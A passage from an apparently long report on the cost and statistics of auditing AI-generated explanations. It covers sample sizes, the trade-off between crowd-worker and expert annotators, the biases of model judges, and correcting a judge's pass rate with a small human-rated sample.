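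The cost of an audit depends heavily on what annotators are asked. Workers took about a minute to fill in Wiegreffe and colleagues' detailed form, but only 35 to 39 seconds to accept or reject five explanations of the same answer, or less than 8 seconds per explanation. That may be enough time to judge a sentence about why people keep lanterns at home, but it is too short to open an expense file and look for a manager's approval. The lowest costs in the table therefore apply only when annotators have almost nothing to check.

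Palta and colleagues paid about $1,000 for 3,000 ratings. Because of the cost, they first ran a small pilot in which four people compared arguments by four models, then used only the winner, GPT-4o, in the main study. This was reasonable because they wanted to know whether any model could change people's minds, but an organisation that uses four models and can afford to audit only one learns nothing about the other three.

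Human ratings aren't always the most expensive part of an evaluation. To test whether a model's decision depended on the evidence it cited, Lee and colleagues also edited that evidence in the image and ran the model again. Each edit took about 90 seconds on a specialised processor. Applying the test to all their training explanations would have required about 121,600 edits, or 3,040 hours of processor time. Instead, three people rated a sample of 240 explanations, and a model judge rated the rest.

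### How many explanations does an auditor need?

The simplest audit estimates what share of explanations pass. If a share *p* of *n* randomly sampled explanations pass, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 300 explanations and a pass rate of 85%, it is 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/300) ≈ 0.04, or 4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 81% and 89%. Halving the margin takes four times as many explanations.

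Comparing two systems takes more, because both pass rates are uncertain. Suppose one system's true pass rate is 85% and the other's is 88%. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), using the usual 5% threshold for significance. The number of explanations per system is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 0.03² ≈ 2,030

Auditing about 2,030 explanations at $0.60 each costs about $1,220 per system. With 300 explanations per system, the auditor would have an 80% chance of noticing an improvement only if the pass rate rose from 85% to about 92%.

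If both systems explain the same decisions, the auditor can save money by comparing them case by case. Both systems' explanations will tend to pass on easy cases and fail on hard ones, so much of the chance variation cancels out. For example, if the two explanations get the same result in 89% of cases, about 950 cases are enough. At two explanations per case, that is 1,900 explanations, less than half of the 4,060 required for two separate samples.

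Detecting rare failures requires the largest samples. Suppose one explanation in 1,000 gives an employee a reason that is the opposite of company policy. The chance that a random sample of *n* explanations contains no such failure is 0.999 to the power of *n*, so an auditor needs 2,995 explanations for a 95% chance that the sample contains at least one. With 300 explanations, the chance is only 26%. An auditor who finds no failures in 300 explanations can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. In a system that makes 100,000 decisions a year, that could still mean almost 1,000 failures.

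The table gives the cost of the ratings at crowd-worker prices and with experts. The expert price of $50 per explanation is our assumption, based on three experts each spending ten minutes at $100 an hour.

| What the auditor wants to know | Explanations | Crowd workers at $0.60 | Experts at $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass rate of about 85%, to within 4 points | 300 | $180 | $15,000 |
| The same, to within 2 points | 1,225 | $735 | $61,000 |
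| Whether a system passes 85% or 88% of the time, compared with another | 2,030 per system | $1,220 per system | $101,500 per system |
| Whether a one-in-1,000 failure occurs (95% chance of seeing one) | 2,995 | $1,800 | $150,000 |

These sample sizes are probably too small. The last row is based on the assumption that annotators recognise the failure when they see it. If they miss it one time in five, the auditor needs about 3,740 explanations instead of 2,995.

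The other rows allow for chance in which explanations are sampled, but not in who rates them. If the same three annotators rate everything and happen to be strict, a larger sample of explanations won't correct the result. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that detecting a significant difference takes a larger budget once the calculation allows for raters' habits across items. On one measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 for a dataset of toxicity ratings, and from 40 to 100 for a dataset called DICES. These tasks differ from rating explanations, so the figures won't carry over directly. Still, three annotators per explanation is a compromise with the budget, and no one has shown that it is enough.

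### Three annotators or three times as many explanations?

An auditor with $180 can buy 900 ratings, enough for three annotators on each of 300 explanations or one on each of 900. The second option is better if the auditor only wants the share of positive ratings. Because annotators partly agree, a second rating of the same explanation provides less information than a first rating of a new one. With 85% positive ratings and a kappa of 0.4, the margin of error is 3.1 points for 300 explanations rated three times and 2.3 points for 900 rated once.

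*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar pattern for emotion labels, where the task was to predict how a whole panel of annotators would label each item. One extra label improved the predictions considerably, and a second improved them by only about a third as much. In a simulation with 15 combinations of data and budget, spreading the labels over more items always did better than concentrating them on fewer, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

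But with one annotator per explanation, the auditor can't measure agreement or tell that a second reader would have found the missing approval. A sensible compromise is to have one annotator rate most explanations and three rate a random subset. With the same 900 ratings, the auditor could have 600 explanations rated once and 100 rated three times.

### When annotators have to be experts

Crowd workers can judge whether a photograph shows a person on a surfboard, but most lack the expertise to tell whether an explanation of a diagnosis leaves out a relevant test result. The cost of expertise depends on the field and the country. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) paid photography and image specialists about $10 an hour, less than crowd workers earned in some of the other studies. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. If three experts each spent ten minutes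 on each of 2,995 explanations, the total would be about $15,000 at $10 an hour and $750,000 at $500 an hour.

Ten minutes may also be too little. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) had three engineers compare plans and code for testing AI agents, with access to the agents' source code and activity logs. After a two-hour training session, they averaged 68 minutes per case. At the assumed $100 an hour, three such annotators would cost $340 per case, or $102,000 for a sample of 300.

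Most of that time presumably goes on reading the material. If several explanations concern the same file, an annotator can read it once and rate them all. If a file takes nine minutes to read and each explanation takes one minute to rate, four explanations take 40 minutes when each concerns a different file, but 13 when they all concern the same one. The drawback is that an annotator who misunderstands the shared file may get all four ratings wrong.

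Many researchers respond by rating fewer explanations. Pawar and colleagues had to compare explanations with case descriptions that averaged 57 sentences in one dataset and 72 in the other. They rated only a small subset because manual evaluation was "very time consuming". *TRIAGE* (2026), which concerns explanations of medical risk predictions, states, "Expert evaluation does not scale." Two clinicians read 120 explanations for that study, which limited it to a few dozen cases.

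A bigger budget doesn't always make an audit easier to run, because experts are scarce and get tired. In *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), human evaluation of answers to medical questions took an average of 3,708 minutes, or almost 62 hours. A hospital would have to find that time among staff who also see patients. *Evaluating the Evaluators* limited each expert to 30 images a day to prevent fatigue. At 30 explanations a day, three experts who each rate all 2,995 explanations would need 100 working days, or about five months. Fifteen experts sharing the same work could finish in 20 days, but the auditor would have to recruit and train five times as many people.

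Even quick ratings can take days to collect. Each annotator for *CEI* finished in one session of 50 to 70 minutes, but collecting all the ratings took 12 days, and settling disagreements took 8 hours spread over 3 more days. If a developer changes the system every week, the results of such an audit describe a version that is no longer in use.

### Why the cost recurs

Once people have established that a hotel claim should pass, a developer can use that reference answer for years to test every new model at almost no cost. But a justification rating applies to only one text. A new model writes a different explanation, which someone has to read even if the claim, the file and the decision are the same.

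The same model can also write very different explanations after a small change to its prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few example explanations in each prompt, first from existing datasets and later ones they had written themselves, while keeping the model and the questions the same. Workers who compared the results preferred the explanations based on the new examples in 79.6% of cases and those based on examples from CoS-E in 6.9%, with ties in the rest. Against examples from ECQA, the split was 74.7% to 15.9%, and for the entailment task it was 42.4% to 30.8%. The researchers could have learned little about the new explanations from ratings of the old ones.

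A change of policy can make old ratings wrong even if the system still produces the same text. In an earlier example, "the manager's approval is dated after the stay" was a bad reason for rejecting a hotel bill. If the company starts requiring approval before the stay, the explanation becomes a good one, although the annotators who failed it were right at the time. The auditor can keep the old explanations but has to collect new ratings for those the new rule affects.

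Developers also try many versions of a system before they choose one. For two of the models in *e-ViL*, the researchers tested three batch sizes, three learning rates and three ways of combining the training objectives, or up to 27 combinations per model. At $108 to $117 each, evaluating all 27 by hand on one dataset would have cost about $3,000 per model. The researchers said that using human evaluation to choose settings was "prohibitively expensive" and used automatic scores instead, although none of these correlated with the human ratings at more than 0.29 across the three datasets.

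An organisation that can afford to run an AI system could pay for any of the audits in the table above at crowd-worker prices. Repeating them is harder, especially with experts. Suppose a company changes its prompt or model every two weeks and wants to detect a drop of three points from 88% each time. It would need 26 samples of about 2,030 explanations a year, which would cost some $32,000 at $0.60 per explanation or $2.6 million at $50. It would also have to find annotators every two weeks and have them rate some old explanations to check that they are no stricter than the last group. Developers are therefore tempted to use model judges, which cost between $0.06 and $17 per 1,000 explanations in the estimates by Lee and colleagues and *AnomalyJev* (2026), compared with $600 for crowd workers.

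### Would a smaller sample do?

Some questions can be answered without rating thousands of explanations every two weeks. If 20% of a system's explanations are bad, a random sample of 30 will almost certainly contain at least one bad explanation and will contain six on average. That is enough to stop a release, and having experts rate the sample would cost $1,500. A sample of 50 has a 95% chance of including at least one example of any problem that affects 6% of explanations or more, so it is a good way for developers to find out what kinds of mistakes to fix.

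Small samples give weak evidence that a system is good or has improved. With 30 explanations and a pass rate of 85%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. A developer who rates 30 explanations before and after each change will often see the pass rate rise or fall by several points even when the quality of the explanations hasn't changed, and so may keep a worse version.

An auditor can also sample more explanations from cases where failures are more likely or would do more harm. Suppose a company's system makes 100,000 decisions a year, and 100 of its explanations contain a serious failure, which is the one-in-1,000 rate from before. The auditor suspects that most failures concern rejected claims with a manager's approval on file. There are 5,000 such claims, and they include 80 of the 100 failures, a rate of 1.6%. A random sample of 186 from this group has a 95% chance of containing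 a failure. If experts charge $50 per explanation, this sample costs $9,300 instead of $150,000.

The saving depends on guessing correctly where the failures are. The other 20 failures are spread over 95,000 decisions, and the auditor would need a random sample of more than 14,000 of those decisions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the auditor had suspected foreign invoices instead, the 186 explanations might have contained no failures, and the company might have concluded that its system was safe. At least part of every sample should therefore be random, so that the audit has a chance of finding unexpected problems.

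The auditor also has to correct for the uneven sampling before reporting an overall pass rate. Suppose annotators rate 200 explanations from the high-risk group, of which 60% pass, and 200 from the rest, of which 90% pass. The pass rate in the combined sample is 75%, but the high-risk group makes up only 5% of all decisions, so the estimate for the whole system is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 90% = 88.5%, with a margin of error of 4 points. A purely random sample of 400 would have reduced the margin to about 3 points but included only about 20 high-risk cases, too few for a precise estimate of that group's pass rate.

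Risk-weighted samples therefore suit a company that knows which failures it fears and wants to find examples of them. They can also give a reasonable estimate of the overall pass rate if the auditor records how likely each case was to be picked. They don't make it much cheaper to detect a three-point change across the whole system, and they can't rule out a rare failure that nobody has thought of.

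## Can a model do the judging instead?

A model judge can rate an explanation in seconds for a few cents or less, and can already help people find bad explanations. But an auditor who wants to report a pass rate still needs people to rate some of the explanations, because a model judge may be much stricter or more lenient than people. It can also agree with people most of the time and still miss the failures they notice.

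### From word overlap to model judges

The earliest automatic scores compared a generated explanation with a human-written one. The best of them had a correlation of only 0.293 with the human ratings in *e-ViL*. One reason is that two good explanations may have few words in common. Another is that changing one word can reverse an explanation's meaning. For example, "The bill exceeds the limit and the file contains no approval" supports rejecting a claim. Changing "no" to "an" makes the sentence support paying it, even though the two versions share almost all their words.

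Models have similar problems when comparing text with images. Lee and colleagues tried using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture, to check whether the picture supported an explanation's claims. Its kappa with the majority view of three people was about zero, meaning that they agreed about as often as chance would predict.

Researchers can also train a scorer on human ratings, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did with ratings of whether entailment explanations were acceptable. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues later tested that scorer on explanations for entailment, fact-checking and the detection of false statements in summaries. On all three tasks, it followed human ratings more closely than three metrics based on large language models did. However, it was trained to predict general acceptability, which Wiegreffe and colleagues found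 to be only weakly related to whether an explanation supports the answer.

*ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a general-purpose model can replace one human rater. Five crowd workers rated each of 3,500 explanations of commonsense answers on eight criteria. The researchers then replaced one randomly chosen worker with a model and recalculated agreement between raters, using Krippendorff's alpha. With GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral, agreement stayed the same or rose on most criteria. With Gemma 2, a smaller model, it fell on all but three.

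A model that tends to give the most common rating will agree with more people than a worker who notices something unusual, so a rise in agreement doesn't mean the model is better than the worker it replaced.

Brassard and colleagues also compared the models' ratings with the majority rating of all five workers. The highest correlation was 0.93 for whether the explanation shows the difference between the possible answers, 0.84 for which answer it supports, and only 0.54 for whether it contains unnecessary information. Adding a model's ratings to those of two workers slightly improved the match with the five-worker majority, to 0.83, while adding a third worker's ratings improved it to 0.89. This comparison favours people, because the third worker's ratings also counted towards the majority. A fairer test would compare both options with the ratings of a separate group.

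### A judge that is stricter than people

Lee and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge whether an image supported an explanation's main claims about it. With a simple prompt, which they tried first, its agreement with the human majority was low (kappa = 0.145). For example, it accepted a claim that a picture showed "security personnel" when it showed people in ordinary clothes with identification badges. When they had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate facts and check every one, it rejected far too many good explanations.

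The researchers then wrote more precise rules, added five worked examples and switched to GPT-6 Astra. Kappa rose to 0.418. They made all three changes together, so it's unclear which one helped most. Next they tested the new judge on 300 more explanations, with three people voting on each.

| | People passed it | People failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed it | 238 | 9 |
| Judge failed it | 33 | 20 |

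People also passed 238 (96.4%) of the 247 explanations that the judge passed. But people passed 271 of all 300, so they would have passed about 90% of 247 explanations chosen at random.

The judge rejected more explanations than people did (53 compared with 29), and 33 of the 42 disagreements were explanations that only the judge rejected. Lee and colleagues conclude that the judge is conservative. However, it also passed 9 of the 29 explanations that people rejected (31%), while rejecting only 12% of those that people passed. Most disagreements were needless rejections because people passed many more explanations than they rejected.

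The judge cost about $0.017 and took two seconds per explanation. Lee and colleagues put the cost of human rating at $0.60 per explanation, about 35 times as much. This comparison leaves out the human ratings needed to develop and test the judge. People had to rate 300 explanations for the test alone, so the judge saves money only if it goes on to rate many more than that.

A claim about an image can be true without supporting the decision, so the researchers tested support separately. GPT-5's kappa with people was 0.992, and even a small entailment classifier reached 0.953. But the task was easy, since the judge read only the explanation and judged whether it supported the conclusion that the image was persuasive. Some explanations contain phrases like "The image fails to be persuasive because", which state the conclusion whether or not the argument is any good.

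A third test came closer to measuring justification. Three people and GPT-5 rated 240 explanations from 1 to 5 for whether the claims matched the image and the reasoning supported the decision. Among explanations that GPT-5 gave an average of at least 4, 98.5% also averaged at least 4 from people. This figure means little without knowing what share of all 240 explanations people rated that highly, and it leaves out good explanations that GPT-5 rated lower. The people also saw the message that the image was meant to convey, while GPT-5 saw only the image, the decision and the explanation.

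### Judges that pass almost everything

Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, found model judges that were more lenient than people. For each of eight bugs, they had the model gpt-5-mini explain three times why the program had failed. Twelve people with a background in software engineering passed or failed each of the 24 explanations on four criteria. Three inexpensive models, including gpt-5-mini, did the same.

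| Criterion | People's pass rate | Judges' average pass rate | Judges' average agreement with people | Agreement if a judge passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91.0% | 92.5% | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| Explains the cause clearly | 78.1% | 93.4% | 74.3% | 78.1% |
| Suggests what to do | 90.3% | 95.6% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| Is brief enough | 58.3% | 90.3% | 57.9% | 58.3% |

Porbeck and colleagues conclude that model judges are a reliable substitute for people on the first three criteria. But on average, the judges agreed with people slightly less often than a program that passed every explanation would have. Of the three judges, Grok 4.1 Fast agreed with people most often on whether explanations suggest what to do (90.3%), and it did so by passing every explanation.

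This doesn't prove that the judges were bad. Other figures in the paper imply that at least half of the participants passed each explanation on each of the first three criteria, so no judge could have beaten a program that passed every explanation. The sample contained no clear failures on these criteria, so it can't show whether the judges would have noticed one.

Each judge also rated each explanation 12 times. Depending on the criterion, a judge gave the same answer all 12 times for 69% to 76% of explanations on average, while the 12 people were unanimous on 0% to 42%. This consistency is convenient, but repeated ratings from one judge are not independent opinions.

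It's unclear why these judges were lenient and Lee and colleagues' judge was strict, because the models, tasks and instructions all differed. In Kong and colleagues' study of fact-checks, ChatGPT was also more lenient than the students. Since a judge can err in either direction, an auditor has to measure its bias before relying on its pass rate.

Checking a model judge against experts takes more than a handful of cases. In *Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), models explained why physics simulation code was invalid, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 488 of these explanations. One expert checked a random 20. The expert and the judge agreed on whether the explanation identified a real defect in 19 cases, and on whether it made a false claim about the code in 18. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 99% on the first question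 and from 70% to 97% on the second.

The evidence that the judge catches failures is even weaker. The expert found false claims in only four explanations. The judge flagged all four, plus two that the expert had accepted. But a judge that catches only about half of all false claims could still catch all four by chance. Berman and colleagues also gave the judge a correct version of the code to compare with the faulty one, which an auditor of a live system usually wouldn't have. And there was only one expert, so nobody knows how often a second would have disagreed.

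### Does a judge's explanation support its own verdict?

Judges often explain their ratings, but their explanations may not justify the ratings. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used an automated check for this in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. The judges assessed answers to medical and scientific questions.

1. The judge receives an answer and one criterion. It returns a verdict on whether the answer meets the criterion, along with a short explanation.
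2. A second model receives the answer, the criterion, the verdict and the judge's explanation.
3. If the verdict is "met", the second model checks that the explanation supports every required part of the criterion. If the verdict is "not met", the explanation has to identify only one part that is missing, contradicted or insufficient.
4. If the explanation points to the opposite verdict, gives no adequate reason for this one or stays too vague, the second model marks the judgement inconsistent.
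5. The consistency score is the share of checked judgements that the second model marks consistent.

Suppose the criterion requires an explanation to say both that the hotel bill is over the limit and that no manager approved it. A judge reads "The hotel bill of $260 exceeds the $200 limit" and returns "met, because it cites the limit". The second model should mark this answer inconsistent, because the judge's reason doesn't address approval. "Not met, because it doesn't mention approval" would be consistent.

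Suppose the judge returns "met, because it cites the limit and the missing approval". This reason supports the verdict but is false. The second model has the original text and may notice the error, but its task is only to check whether the reason logically supports the verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues found that a judge's explanation can point to a wrong verdict about as clearly as to a right one, so an explanation that fits the verdict doesn't show that the verdict is correct.

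Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of using judges in eight settings, which combined two judges, two subject areas and two models that wrote the answers. In seven of the eight, judges were more consistent when they gave the verdict before the explanation. An explanation written after the verdict can't have influenced it, and may only be a justification added afterwards. A high consistency score is therefore no evidence that the explanation is faithful. Verdict-first judges were also the most accurate in five of the eight, so the order may still be a good choice for other reasons.

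Consistency was also higher in seven of eight settings when judges gave a true-or-false verdict instead of a score from 0 to 10. It's easier to justify a verdict of "not met" than to explain why an answer deserves a 6 and not a 7.

Having a judge check all the criteria at once, which an auditor might do to save money, lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller judge became more lenient, especially on criteria near the beginning and middle of the list.

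These accuracy figures measure how often the judges agree with the majority vote of three stronger models, not with people. One of the three, GPT-OSS-120B, was also the second model in the consistency check. If it tends to miss certain kinds of mistakes, those mistakes could go undetected in both measures.

### Is it enough to agree as well as people do?

Researchers often argue that a model judge is good enough if it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. This makes some sense, because human annotators make mistakes and have different standards, so a model can't reasonably be expected to match all of them. If replacing an annotator with a model doesn't change the level of agreement, the model seems no worse than the annotator.

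Human agreement is too low a standard for a model judge when people hardly agree with each other. When workers in a study by Wiegreffe and colleagues judged whether GPT-3's entailment explanations supported the answer, two workers gave the same rating only about 52% of the time. A judge that flipped a coin would have matched them 50% of the time, so by this standard it would be almost as good as a person, although its ratings would be worthless.

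The argument can also fail when people agree fairly well. Suppose three annotators each misjudge 10% of explanations, independently of one another. Any two of them agree 82% of the time. A judge that also makes independent mistakes on 10% of explanations agrees with each annotator equally often, so it meets the standard. But a majority vote of the three annotators is wrong only 2.8% of the time, because two of them are rarely wrong about the same explanation, so replacing the panel with the judge would raise the error rate from 2.8% to 10%. Running the judge three times won't help if it makes the same mistakes each time.

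The model's mistakes may also cluster in one kind of case, such as explanations that overlook a manager's approval. An overall agreement figure can hide this if such cases are rare.

A model judge and the human annotators used to test it can also share a weakness. If none of them saw the file, they could agree perfectly and all miss the same approval.

To detect this, an auditor can include explanations with known faults. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) did this with explanations that reconcile apparent contradictions. For example, Cassie hates coffee but buys it every day, and the explanation might be that her job is to buy it for her coworkers. The judge assessed whether the second statement follows from the first together with the explanation, and whether the explanation contradicts the first statement.

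These are ordinary entailment questions, so the researchers could choose a judge using an existing dataset with labels from 100 people per item. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, gave the most common label for 94.5% of the items on which at least 80 of the 100 people agreed. The researchers then gave it explanations that sounded relevant but didn't resolve the contradiction, and it rejected almost all of them.

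An auditor could similarly have a model judge whether the decision follows from the policy, the file and the explanation together, and test the model on files that contain an approval. The model would also need a rule against explanations that only restate the decision. Otherwise, it could treat "This claim breaches company policy" as true and pass the explanation, because the rejection follows from that sentence.

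A model judge may also prefer its own text, but the evidence is inconclusive. Among Porbeck and colleagues' judges, gpt-5-mini was the strictest on all four criteria, even though it had written all the explanations. It may be just as strict with other models' explanations, but the study didn't include any. When Chan and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B judge explanations by 13 models, it passed 47% of its own and 61% to 63% of those by three GPT-5.6 models, with all of them reasoning before they answered. Its own explanations may have deserved an even lower pass rate, and only human ratings of the same explanations could show whether they did.

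An auditor can test whether a judge model favors its own explanations by having people and the judge rate explanations by several models, including the judge. Suppose the judge passes 90% of its own explanations and people pass 80% of them, while the judge passes 78% of the other models' explanations and people pass 76%. The judge's pass rate is 10 points above people's for its own explanations but only 2 points above for the others, which suggests a preference of about 8 points.

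The risk is greatest when a model's own ratings decide which text to keep. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite explanations that GPT-5 had scored below 4, until it scored them at least 4. One rewrite was usually enough. The rewrites may have been much better, or GPT-5 may just have removed whatever it objected to. The researchers sensibly had people check the results.

### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

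An auditor can use a biased judge if people rate a random sample of the same explanations. The difference between the people's pass rate and the judge's on that sample is an estimate of the judge's bias, which the auditor can remove from the overall result. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. For a pass rate, the formula is

corrected pass rate = *J* + (*h* − *j*)

Here *J* is the judge's pass rate on a large set of explanations that people haven't rated, *h* is the people's pass rate on the sample, and *j* is the judge's pass rate on the same sample.

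Suppose the judge from Lee and colleagues' study rates 10,000 more explanations and passes 80% of them. The study's 300 test explanations serve as the human sample. People passed 271 of those (90.3%) and the judge passed 247 (82.3%), so the judge was 8 percentage points too strict. Adding 8 points to 80% gives a corrected pass rate of 88%.

The margin of error is

1.96 × √(*J*(1 − *J*)/*N* + *V*/*n*)

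*N* is the number of explanations that only the judge rated, and *n* is the size of the human sample. *V* is the variance of the differences between people's ratings and the judge's, which equals the share of disagreements minus the square of the bias. People and the judge disagreed on 42 of 300 explanations, so *V* = 0.14 − 0.08² = 0.134. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.16/10,000 + 0.134/300) = 0.042, or 4.2 points.

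This is worse than ignoring the judge, since the 300 human ratings alone give a pass rate of 90.3% with a margin of 3.3 points. The judge disagreed with people so often that the correction added more uncertainty than the extra 10,000 ratings removed. Roughly, this version of the method helps only if the judge disagrees with people less often than people give explanations a failing rating.

The auditor can improve the result by giving the judge less weight. The formula becomes *h* + *w*(*J* − *j*), which is the same as before when the weight *w* is 1. The best weight depends on how closely the two sets of ratings match in the sample, and is about 0.34 here. The corrected pass rate is then 90.3% + 0.34 × (80% − 82.3%) = 89.5%, with a margin of 3.0 points.

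The last row of the table shows the results for a hypothetical better judge that wrongly fails 6 of the 300 explanations, wrongly passes 3, and passes 87% of the other 10,000.

| Method | Estimated pass rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 explanations | 80.0% | 0.8 points, ignoring its bias |
| People alone, 300 explanations | 90.3% | 3.3 points |
| Both, judge at full weight | 88.0% | 4.2 points |
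| Both, judge at a weight of 0.34 | 89.5% | 3.0 points |
| Both, with a more accurate judge at full weight | 88.0% | 2.1 points |

The model judge's ratings alone appear to give the most precise estimate, but the margin of error covers only the chance variation in which explanations the judge rated. More ratings by the same judge would shrink that margin without bringing the estimate closer to the human raters' pass rate.

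With a weight of 0.34, the judge is worth about 70 extra human ratings. Those ratings would cost $42 at $0.60 each, while having the judge rate 10,000 explanations costs $170. The judge would save money only if human ratings were expensive. At the $50 per explanation assumed earlier for three experts, 70 ratings would cost $3,500. The more accurate judge would be worth almost 500 extra human ratings.

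The correction relies on the human ratings being right, so if the annotators overlooked approvals in the files, the corrected pass rate will be too high. The human-rated explanations also have to come from the same system as the rest. If a new version writes more persuasive explanations, a judge that used to be 8 points too strict may become too lenient, and adding 8 points would make the error worse. Each new version therefore needs some new human ratings.

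Correcting the pass rate also doesn't show which explanations are bad. To find those, people can read the explanations the judge rejects. In Lee and colleagues' test, reading the 53 rejected explanations out of 300 would have found 20 of the 29 failures. The other nine were among the explanations the judge passed, so people should also read a random sample of those.

This kind of screening can help even when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 explanations contain a serious failure, and the judge makes mistakes at the same rates as in that test. The judge would flag about 69 of the 100 failures, along with about 12,200 good explanations. People would have to read about 177 flagged explanations for each failure they found, compared with 1,000 if they picked explanations at random.
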